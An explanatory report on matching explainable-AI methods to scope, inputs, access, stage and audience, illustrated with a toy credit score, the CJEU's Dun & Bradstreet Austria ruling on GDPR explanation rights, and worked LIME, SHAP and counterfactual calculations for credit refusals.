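# How to choose a method for explaining an AI model, and what a poor choice does to trust

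## What has to be matched when choosing an explanation method

Explainable AI is research into ways of telling people why an AI system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property of a system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The audience belongs in the definition because an explanation that satisfies the engineer who built a system may be useless to a person whose loan application the system rejected.

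Most of these systems use machine learning. A programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. The resulting trained model is a calculation that takes an input (a loan application, an X-ray, a question in English) and returns an output. Some trained models are short enough to read, but neural networks usually are not. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow from input to output.

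A model can get good test results for a bad reason. In a case from 2017, an image classifier had learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag on them. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would never reveal this. Besides exposing such faults, explanations may help a doctor decide whether to follow a model's suggestion, or help someone who was refused a loan contest the refusal.

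Not every output needs an explanation. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) exempts low-stakes uses. Opinions differ even in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers that rated performance as essential and explainability only as recommended.

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Dozens exist, and people often pick one for convenience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of such methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Eight reported not having known which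 method to choose, which is more striking because the sample probably leans towards people who like these methods. The sample is also small.

Whether a method suits a task depends on its scope (one output or the model's whole behaviour), the kind of input, how much of the model's internals the explainer can access, the stage of the system's life cycle, and who will read the explanation.

### A toy credit score

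Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who gets 30 points or more:

points = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years at the address − 20 × missed payments

An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The score is 30 + 10 − 20 = 20 points, and the lender refuses the loan.

This score is a readable model (called "intrinsically interpretable" in the literature), meaning its form is simple enough that its own parts serve as the explanation. Anyone who can multiply can check the refusal. Real credit models have more inputs, which often interact, but the right answer is known for this toy model, so it is easy to see what any given explanation leaves out.

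The alternative to a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces for a model that is already trained. The distinction is not always clear. *Methods Overview* points out that one can explain a linear model's prediction by multiplying each value by its coefficient, which here gives 30, 10 and −20. Subtracting the average applicant's figures from these gives Shapley values, which most people class as a post-hoc method. Size also blurs the distinction. According to the March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone with full access to it.

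### Scope

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for its behavior over a whole population of inputs. The easiest way to tell which one a reader needs is to ask what they want to know. For their interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system and matched each type of question to methods for answering it. Here are several of those questions, applied to the toy score.

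| Question | Answer | Account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get a refusal? | Income brought 30 points and the address 10. The missed payment took off 20. The total fell 10 points short. | Local |
| What if the applicant earned 500 euros more? | 25 points, so still a refusal. | Local |
| What would have led to approval? | An income of 4,000 euros, or four years at the address, or no missed payment. | Local |
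| How does the lender score people? | By the formula and the 30-point threshold. | Global |
| How much does a missed payment matter? | It cancels 2,000 euros of monthly income, or four years at the address, for every applicant. | Global |

The local answers are the ones the applicant can use, but they don't reveal a serious fault in the formula. Someone with no income, no missed payments and six years at the same address scores exactly 30 points and gets a loan. A reader of the whole formula could spot this quickly.

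A global account may also need more than the formula, because which factor matters most depends on who applies. Suppose the lender's applicants earn between 1,000 and 5,000 euros, have spent between zero and 20 years at their address, and have missed one payment at most. Across that population, years at the address can move the score by 100 points, income by 40 and missed payments by only 20, even though missed payments have the largest coefficient.

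### Inputs

Many explanation methods give a feature attribution, a set of scores meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Someone first has to decide what counts as a part. In a table, the natural choice is a column, such as income, which already means something to the reader.

A single pixel means nothing on its own, so methods for images often score patches instead. In pathology, where a digitised tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, methods may score patches, larger regions, or measured features such as cell density. Innani and colleagues advise using SHAP, a popular feature-scoring method, only for models whose inputs already have a biological meaning. A model that works on raw patches turns each one into a long list of numbers, and a pathologist would learn nothing from a score for the 200th number.

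For text, the unit scored is a word or a piece of a word, which causes trouble with phrases like "not good", whose meaning depends on the combination. In a time series, such as a heart trace, one can score a single reading, a stretch of time or a whole channel. In a graph, such as a network of payments between accounts, one can score the accounts, the payments or whole clusters of both. The Carpentries Incubator training course *Explainability methods overview* says that specialised designs, such as graph networks, often need their own explanation algorithms.

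Many methods remove part of the input and measure how the output changes, so the unit also has to be something that can sensibly be removed. An applicant with "missed payments" set to zero is still an ordinary applicant, but a tissue slide with a patch blacked out no longer looks like tissue, and the model's response to the unnatural image distorts the scores. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the patch or filling it in from the surrounding tissue.

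### Access

Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing more. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights (its learned parameters), gradients (how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in an input or internal value) and internal activity. Customers of a commercial model commonly have only black-box access.

Suppose the lender keeps the formula secret but lets anyone submit test applications and see the points. An outsider starts with the refused applicant, who has 20 points, and changes one thing at a time. The score is 30 with 1,000 euros more income, 25 with one more year at the address, and 40 without the missed payment. The differences are 10, 5 and 20, so the outsider has recovered the whole formula. If the lender shows only its decisions, the same three tests return approval, refusal and approval, so the extra year appears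 to have no effect.

Even the successful version relied on luck, because each factor in this score adds the same amount for every applicant. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the application, so we may learn little about one applicant from three tests around another. Black-box methods therefore need many queries. Innani and colleagues count thousands of model runs per slide for one family of these methods. Methods that use gradients avoid most of those runs, but they need white-box access.

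Confusingly, people also use "black box" for a model that nobody can understand, even with access to its files. The ISO/IEC draft separates the two senses. It uses "closed box" for a model from which a program can get only outputs, such as the lender's secret but readable formula, and "opaque box" for a model that is not readable, such as a large neural network with published weights.

### Deployment stage

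The word "stage" has three meanings in this literature, which are easy to mix up. Innani and colleagues use it to distinguish readable models from post-hoc methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses it to distinguish "ex-ante" methods, which can describe a model before it has decided any particular case, from "ex-post" methods, which need an actual case. Other authors mean a phase in the life of the system. A method can be both post-hoc and ex-ante, though the labels can seem to clash. For example, a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes, is post-hoc because it works on a trained model and ex-ante because it needs no particular decision.

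In this report, "deployment stage" means the point in a system's life when somebody needs the explanation, whether that is design, testing before release, a decision about a person, or monitoring in use. Ramachandram and colleagues describe how the work changes across these stages. During design, developers choose between a readable model and a post-hoc method. Once the system is running, speed matters, because a full explanation of a brain scan doesn't help if it delays stroke treatment. During monitoring, the operator watches for shifts in the explanations, which can be a sign that the model or its data has changed.

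The toy score needs monitoring too, although its formula never changes. If the lender's link to the payment records breaks and every applicant appears to have no missed payments, the refused applicant's 20 points become 40. An explanation of any single approval would look normal, but a weekly average of each factor's contribution would show the missed-payment term dropping to zero.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) finds the life-cycle view largely absent from research on explanations, although it is common in frameworks for trustworthy AI. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars, where safety standards call for particular types of evidence at particular stages. The popular feature-scoring methods already dominate development and verification, but at three other stages current practice does not supply the type of evidence the standards require.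 A team that picks its method by popularity may still lack that evidence.

### Audience

The readers of an explanation are usually developers, expert users such as doctors and loan officers, people affected by a decision, or regulators. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how the audience grows as a system moves from development into use, to include managers, customers, the people the system makes decisions about, and outside auditors.

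Different people would want different things from an explanation of the toy score. The developer wants to find the cases it gets wrong. A loan officer wants to know whether the 20 points reflect something odd in the file, perhaps a missed payment that the applicant has since paid. The applicant wants to know what to contest or change. A regulator may look most closely at the term for years at the address, which works against young people and recent immigrants whether or not anyone intended it.

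The usual technical classifications of explanation methods give little help in choosing one. Liao and colleagues organised theirs around users' questions because the common criteria, apart from scope, reflect the concerns of data scientists. Users also differ in skill, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues that developers and domain experts use these methods correctly more often than other people do.

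### The main families of method

The families below come mostly from the lists in Moshkovitz and colleagues, *Methods Overview* and Innani and colleagues. The stage and audience entries give the usual pattern, and most have exceptions.

| Family | How it works | Scope | Inputs | Access | Deployment stage | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models | The model's own rules or coefficients serve as the explanation. | Both | Mostly tables | White-box | Chosen at design, useful at every stage | Anyone, if the model is small |
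| Feature scoring by queries (LIME, SHAP) | The method varies the input and scores each part by the change in output. | Local; averages give a global view | Any with meaningful units | Black-box | Testing, decisions, monitoring | Developers, expert users |
| Gradient heatmaps | The method uses gradients to colour the parts of an input that most affect the output. | Local | Images, text | White-box | Testing, decisions | Developers, doctors |
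| Feature-effect plots and importance rankings | The method shows how average output or error responds when one feature changes. | Global | Mostly tables | Black-box | Testing, monitoring | Developers, regulators |
| Counterfactual explanations | The method looks for a change to the input that would have changed the output. | Local | Mostly tables | Usually black-box | Decisions | Affected people |
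| Example-based methods | The method shows similar cases, or training cases that influenced the output. | Local | Any | Mostly white-box | Testing, decisions | Developers, expert users |
| Concept-based methods | The method measures how far a human idea, such as "dying tissue", affects the output. | Both | Images, text | White-box | Testing | Developers, expert users |
| Analysis of internals (mechanistic interpretability) | Researchers trace or alter activity inside the model to find what produces a behaviour. | Both | Mostly text and images | White-box | Testing | Developers, auditors |
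| Stated reasoning | A language model writes out its reasons along with its answer. | Local | Text | Black-box, if the provider shows it | Decisions, monitoring | Anyone |

### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

A method can match all five matters and still give a wrong account. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Sovrano and colleagues break it into three requirements, which the toy score can illustrate. The explanation should name only features that influenced the output, so "refused because of your age" fails because the formula contains no age. It should include every feature that had an influence, so a list with only income and missed payments fails. It should also cover the model's full rationale. "Refused because of a missed payment" is true but incomplete, because the same applicant with the same missed payment and 1,000 euros more income would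 have got the loan.

A faithful explanation of a model that discriminates will show the discrimination, as Sovrano and colleagues point out, so faithfulness does not mean that the model is good. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient for an explanation to be useful. They give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. They also note that the available tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

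Trust is the confidence that a person reading an explanation states or feels in the system, and reliance is how often they act on the system's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from Lee and See, who defined trust in automation as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability, and distinguished it from reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by observing what people do with the system's advice.

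Trust and reliance can differ, since a clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which means following its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

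The amount of reliance is a poor target. Suppose a system gives two loan officers the same 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 80 are correct. The first officer follows all of them and makes 80 correct decisions. The second follows 70 of the correct recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones, and does the opposite in the other 25 cases. The second officer relies on the system less but makes 85 correct decisions. Both might give the same answer on a questionnaire about trust.

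In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents said that greater trust was a goal of their explanations. Only four had run a study with users.

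## The refused phone contract in CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. It cited an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The woman, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. Her dispute went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Its 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sets out how much a person in her position can demand to know.

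Her right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 largely forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, put their own side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and CK's case turned on what those six words mean. (The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation in Article 86, and US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.)

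CK needed a local explanation of a decision based on a table of facts about her, and the explanation had to be written for her as the person affected. She had no access to the model, not even black-box access, while the agency could inspect all of it.

### What the agency told her

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and the court found that she could not work out from this how the agency had arrived at her score.

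The phrase would not have helped an expert much either. If income and years at an address have equal weights, income affects the score far more when the agency counts it in euros than when it counts it in thousands of euros.

The information also contradicted the refusal. It included a score showing that CK had very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, found it highly likely that the agency's information was untrue.

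The 2019 ruling was final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and in January 2020 the city refused, saying the agency had already disclosed enough. She challenged the refusal before the Vienna court, which then had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her. The judges regarded this as a technical question and appointed a university professor to answer it.

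### What the expert wanted disclosed

The professor's report of February 2022 set four minimum requirements:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula, in a form that returns her score when someone puts in the numbers
- the value that the agency gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

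The last two matter because a credit score often converts each fact into points and then adds up the points. Suppose an agency gives 12 points to everyone aged 25 to 34 and 15 points to everyone aged 35 to 44. A woman of 34 would learn that she got 12 points and that the next bracket starts at 35. The expert wanted this information for every factor, along with the highest and lowest values each could take.

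An agency could meet all four requirements with a formula it had never used, so the expert also wanted at least 100 scores for other people that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The agency would document each score in the same way, or only a sample of at least 25 chosen by the court. It would have to explain every score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems.

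This is close to an audit. It would show whether the stated formula was the one actually used, but few phone customers could make much use of the file, and disclosing it would expose other people's credit data. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

### What the Court required

In February 2025 the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The court reasoned that the right exists so that people can contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must show the person which of their data the system used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex.

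The Court also ruled that sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Either could be perfectly faithful to the model but unsuited to the reader. A formula with hundreds of terms, for example, would not help the applicant understand the decision. The Court's objection is to complex formulas, though, so a lender that used the toy credit score from the previous section might do well to send its formula, with a sentence on the 30-point threshold.

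The phrase "actually applied" deals with CK's contradictory score. If the agency had never given her the profile on which the operator acted, she could obtain it through her general right of access to her data. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result the agency had reported to her, the agency had to explain how it had produced the one the operator used.

The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a national law cannot fix the outcome in advance.

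The judgment contains one concrete suggestion for the explanation. The Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

### How a counterfactual explanation works

Many different changes to an application could turn a refusal into an approval, so the standard method looks for the smallest. Call the applicant's data x, the altered data x′ and the model's score f. The task is then an optimisation problem:

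minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 30 and x′ being an allowed change

Here d measures how far x′ is from x, and 30 is the toy lender's threshold. The last condition excludes changes that make no sense, such as a negative number of missed payments.

The refused applicant in the toy example has 20 points, with an income of 3,000 euros a month, two years at the address and one missed payment. Any one of three changes would have led to approval, and which is the smallest depends on how distance is measured. The table shows the sum of the absolute changes, calculated in three ways. In the last column, each change is divided by that feature's range among the lender's applicants, which was 4,000 euros for income, 20 years for time at the address and one for missed payments.

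| Change | New score | Distance, income in thousands of euros | Distance, income in euros | Distance as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income of 4,000 euros | 30 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Four years at the address | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |

With income in thousands of euros, the first two changes are equal in size. Measuring income in euros makes the missed payment the smallest change, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Dividing by the range removes the effect of the units, and four years at the address becomes the smallest change. So the lender's choice of distance measure can determine which explanation the applicant gets.

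The answer also depends on how the lender combines the changes. Adding absolute changes tends to produce an answer that changes only one or two factors. If the lender squares each scaled change before adding, the smallest total comes from spreading the change across factors, and the answer becomes about 138 euros more income together with about 21 more months at the address. This answer is mathematically as good as the others but harder to act on.

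For the toy score, anyone can find these answers by hand. For a neural network, a program has to search. A common approach turns the threshold into a penalty:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ × (the number of points by which f(x′) falls short of 30)

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a result that falls short of the threshold. In the toy case, with distances measured as shares of the range, leaving the application unchanged gives a penalty of λ × 10, and adding two years gives a penalty of 0.1. At λ = 0.005, the penalty for no change is 0.05, which is lower, so the search returns the original application. At λ = 0.02, it is 0.2, so the search returns the application with two more years. The program raises λ until the result crosses the threshold. In a complicated model, two searches may end at different answers, both of them true.

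### Which answer helps the applicant

The smallest change in the table is the least useful to someone who needs a loan now, because the only way to get two more years at an address is to wait. Waiting helps only if nothing else changes. If the lender raises its threshold to 35 in the meantime, the applicant returns with 30 points and is refused again.

Most people cannot raise their income by a third at short notice, but that increase may still be the right answer for somebody who forgot to declare a second job.

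Removing the missed payment is the largest change by the scaled distance, and it would bring the score to 40, well clear of the threshold. An applicant who really missed the payment can't undo that, and paying late doesn't help if the lender counts past misses. But if the record is wrong, this is the counterfactual the applicant most needs, because correcting the record would reverse the decision. For someone contesting a refusal, the best counterfactual is often one that points to a fact they can check.

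A program that advises applicants on what to change would normally hold age, sex and place of birth fixed, because applicants can't act on advice to change them. But these limits can hide discrimination. A refused woman might learn nothing more important than that a man with the same record would have got the contract, and the expert in CK's case gave sex as an example of the data behind a score. A lender could run the search twice, once with only the changes the applicant can make and once with every feature free to vary.

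Even a well-chosen counterfactual includes only some of the inputs. The CJEU wants people to understand which of their data the system used, so a single counterfactual would probably have to come with a full list of that data.

A counterfactual also cannot show that the lender used the score it describes. Suppose the toy lender's computer secretly takes off another 15 points for the applicant's postcode, which leaves a real score of 5. The applicant would be refused under either the published formula or the secret one, and so has no reason to suspect anything. The lender bases its counterfactuals on the published formula, and advises that an income of 4,000 euros or no missed payment would have been enough. The real score would then be only 15 or 25, so an applicant who met either condition would still be refused. The expert's 100 comparison cases could expose the secret deduction, because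 the published formula would fail to reproduce some of the scores. CK could see that something was wrong only because the stated score was so good.

### What authorities and courts did next

The judgment sent CK's case back to the Vienna court, which had to apply it to the agency. Other authorities and courts began using the judgment within weeks.

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular to the trade body for credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and that an explanation must deal with the individual's own case. It also repeated the Court's suggestion about variations in the data and reminded agencies that it could fine them.

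In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) decided a parallel complaint from 2018 against a credit agency, which it had paused to wait for the CJEU. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency at first denied having any specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent client companies a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness". The agency pleaded trade secrets but never gave the court the material it wanted to protect, despite repeated requests, and the court rejected the plea. This was probably the same agency as in CK's case, since the agencies in both cases went through a merger on 29 September 2021.

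A decision from September 2025 comes closest to testing an explanation against the Court's suggestion. An energy supplier had sent a new customer a welcome email and, within the same minute, a refusal on credit grounds. The score came from the credit agency KSV1870, and the complainant said it was 403 on a scale where lower is better. The supplier apparently refused everyone at 400 or above. So the customer had missed a contract by a few points and needed to know which facts in their file would have lowered the score enough to get it.

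The agency had listed the variables that might enter the score and added that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde dismissed this as trivial in *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), because no other effect is conceivable. The agency had said which way a few variables count, for example that unpaid debts count against a person, but the authority thought any layperson would already know that. It faulted the agency for not showing the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

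The authority ordered more than a counterfactual explanation. The agency had four weeks to disclose the data it had used and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation, and to explain how each input affected the result, all in terms an average person can understand. It also had to describe what the score could mean for a contract. The supplier had to meet the same requirements, although the authority accepted that a firm could not check 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month by hand. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented the customer, announced the decision as a win. Both companies could still appeal.

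That same month, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) in Germany fined a finance company 492,000 euros. According to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* (2025), the company's automated system had wrongly refused credit to applicants with good scores, and the company had not properly answered those who asked why. The HmbBfDI (2025) reduced the fine considerably because the company had worked to improve its answers. The company accepted the fine.

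Other rulings have limited who can claim an explanation. A credit agency usually produces the score while another company makes the decision, and the CJEU held in 2023 that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company relies on it heavily. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had found only that a poor score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, which was not enough without a finding that any such decision about him had taken place.

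German courts have divided over the same question. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumes, unless shown otherwise, that a company that pays for scores lets them influence its decisions. Two appeal courts are stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) requires more than a possible influence, and the OLG München (2025) expects the person to show specifically that a decision in their case rested mainly on the score. On the stricter view, people may need evidence of how a shop used their score before the agency has to explain the score. CK had that evidence because the operator told her. Kellner and Legath's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (2025) discusses a further request to the CJEU about automated credit scoring,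 so the law may change again.

### What the dispute can show about trust

More than five years passed between the final ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. Anyone who was refused a contract of 10 euros a month and then read that their credit was very good would have reason to doubt the agency. This contradiction helped to keep the case going and led the Vienna court to ask whether people must be able to check that an explanation is true.

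No one measured how far CK trusted the score before and after she read the agency's account. She might have fought a clear and accurate explanation just as hard, because it would not have given her the phone contract. Customers who received equally poor explanations but believed them or gave up left no court record.

Nor did CK rely on the score. The operator did that, and the agency wrote its explanation for her.

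## Giving reasons for refused credit with LIME and SHAP

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give them the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to get these. This duty is narrower than the right the CJEU recognised in CK's case, because a US lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the refused applicant in the toy example, "missed payment" and "length of residence" might be enough.

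According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender that refuses credit cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons it gives must be factors it scored, even if an applicant would find them puzzling (the circular's example is the age of a car), and it may not omit a principal one. It also cannot tick the nearest item on a standard form if it used a different factor. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the rules also discourage listing more than four reasons.

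The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, issued the circular for lenders whose models are too complex to explain. It told them that they could not use a model, however complex, if they could not give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check their accuracy, which might not be possible with less readable models.

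The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gave no reason specific to this circular. The agency wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the circular as withdrawn in April 2026.

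The statute still requires specific reasons, and other federal and state authorities share jurisdiction over many lenders. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). According to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), the amendment covers disparate impact (neutral practices that hurt some groups more than others), discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs.

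A lender has to pick out about four inputs that led to a particular refusal, even if its model has hundreds. To do this, it needs a local explanation of a decision based on tabular data. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for producing one.

### How LIME works

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant. The program:

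1. makes up many applicants by varying the real applicant's data
2. sends them to the model and records their scores
3. gives each one a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real applicant
4. fits a small linear model to the weighted scores
5. reports the coefficients of the small model as the explanation

If f is the lender's model, g the small one and x the real applicant, step 4 is:

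minimise the sum over all made-up applicants z of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight w(z) is usually exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²), where d is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME also limits how many features g may use, so that the explanation is short enough to read. These steps need only black-box access to the model.

The toy score is linear, so LIME recovers its coefficients (10, 5 and −20) at any width. Suppose the lender makes the score nonlinear by adding a rule that takes off 12 more points when an applicant has both a missed payment and less than three years at the address. The refused applicant, with two years and one missed payment, then falls from 20 points to 8.

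LIME's estimate of how many points a year at the address adds depends on the size of the neighbourhood. This example varies only the years and weights the made-up applicants equally. Applicants with 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years score 5.5, 8 and 10.5, so the best straight line through them rises by 5 points a year. Those with one, two and three years score 3, 8 and 25, and the best line rises by 11 points a year. With applicants at each whole year from zero to four, it rises by 8.6. Each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood, but the model itself adds 5 points a year and a single jump of 12 points at three years.

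To call two years at an address a reason for refusal, the lender also has to compare it with something. A slope alone doesn't provide that comparison, because five points a year applies equally to someone with two years at an address and someone with 20. Common LIME software makes the comparison by dividing each feature into ranges and scoring the effect of being in the applicant's range, while SHAP makes the comparison explicit.

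### How SHAP works

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) in 2017. It applies a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of a baseline, such as a typical approved applicant.

The calculation starts with the baseline's data and switches one feature at a time to the applicant's value, noting how far the score moves at each switch. The size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, so the method goes through every possible order and takes each feature's average. The formula for feature i is:

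φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

SHAP's contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called local accuracy that LIME does not guarantee. An explanation with local accuracy can still be wrong about individual features, because many different sets of numbers have the same total.

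### How the baseline changes the reasons

In the original toy score, without the extra penalty, each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are, so the order of switching makes no difference. Each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. The table compares the refused applicant with two people who got the loan. One has an income of 4,000 euros, six years at the address and no missed payments, and scores 70 points. The other has an income of 2,000 euros, four years at the address and no missed payments, and scores 40.

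| The refused applicant | Contribution against the 70-point baseline | Contribution against the 40-point baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3,000 euros | −10 | +10 |
| Two years at the address | −20 | −10 |
| One missed payment | −20 | −20 |
| Total | −50 | −20 |
| Score | 20 | 20 |

Income counts against the applicant in the first comparison and in their favour in the second, although the formula and the applicant are the same. With the 70-point baseline, the lender could name all three factors as reasons. With the second baseline, naming income would be wrong, and the missed payment becomes the main reason instead of being tied for main reason.

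The official commentary on Regulation B leaves lenders much of the choice of what to compare an applicant with. According to Blattner and colleagues, a lender may use people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, the average of all applicants, or another method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore give the same person different but truthful reasons. An applicant who is given "income" as a reason can't tell whose income theirs was compared with.

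For a refusal notice, a baseline of people who narrowly passed seems more useful than the average of all applicants, because it shows what separated the applicant from approval. The average includes people whom the lender also refused. SHAP software usually takes a whole sample of people as the baseline and averages the results, so choosing a baseline may only mean choosing a data file.

### When two factors act together

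When we restore the 12-point penalty for having both a missed payment and less than three years at the address, the applicant has 8 points. The baseline is 70 points, so the contributions must add up to −62.

Income still contributes −10. The contributions of the other two features, the change in years from six to two and the missed payment, depend on which switches first. The first to switch takes off 20 points, and the second takes off 32 because it also triggers the 12-point penalty. Each comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each an average of −26, which includes half of the penalty.

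Splitting the penalty equally is reasonable, since neither factor would have triggered it alone. But the two scores of −26 don't show that there is a penalty, or that removing either factor would remove all 12 points of it. If the missed payment turned out to be a recording error, the applicant's score would rise by 32 points, from 8 to 40, not by 26.

### Computing SHAP for a real model

With three features, there are eight ways to mix the applicant's values with the baseline's, and a program can score all of them. With 44 features there are more than 17 trillion, so real programs have to use shortcuts. Which shortcut a program can use depends on its access to the model.

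KernelSHAP needs only black-box access. It scores a sample of the mixtures and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it scored every mixture. For a mixture that takes s of the n features from the applicant, the weight is:

(n − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s features from n) × s × (n − s) ]

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to mixtures with very few or nearly all of the applicant's values, because these show most clearly what one feature does. Its drawback is that explaining one refusal with 3,000 mixtures and a baseline sample of 100 people takes 300,000 runs of the model. A smaller sample is quicker, but the contributions may change each time the explanation is computed.

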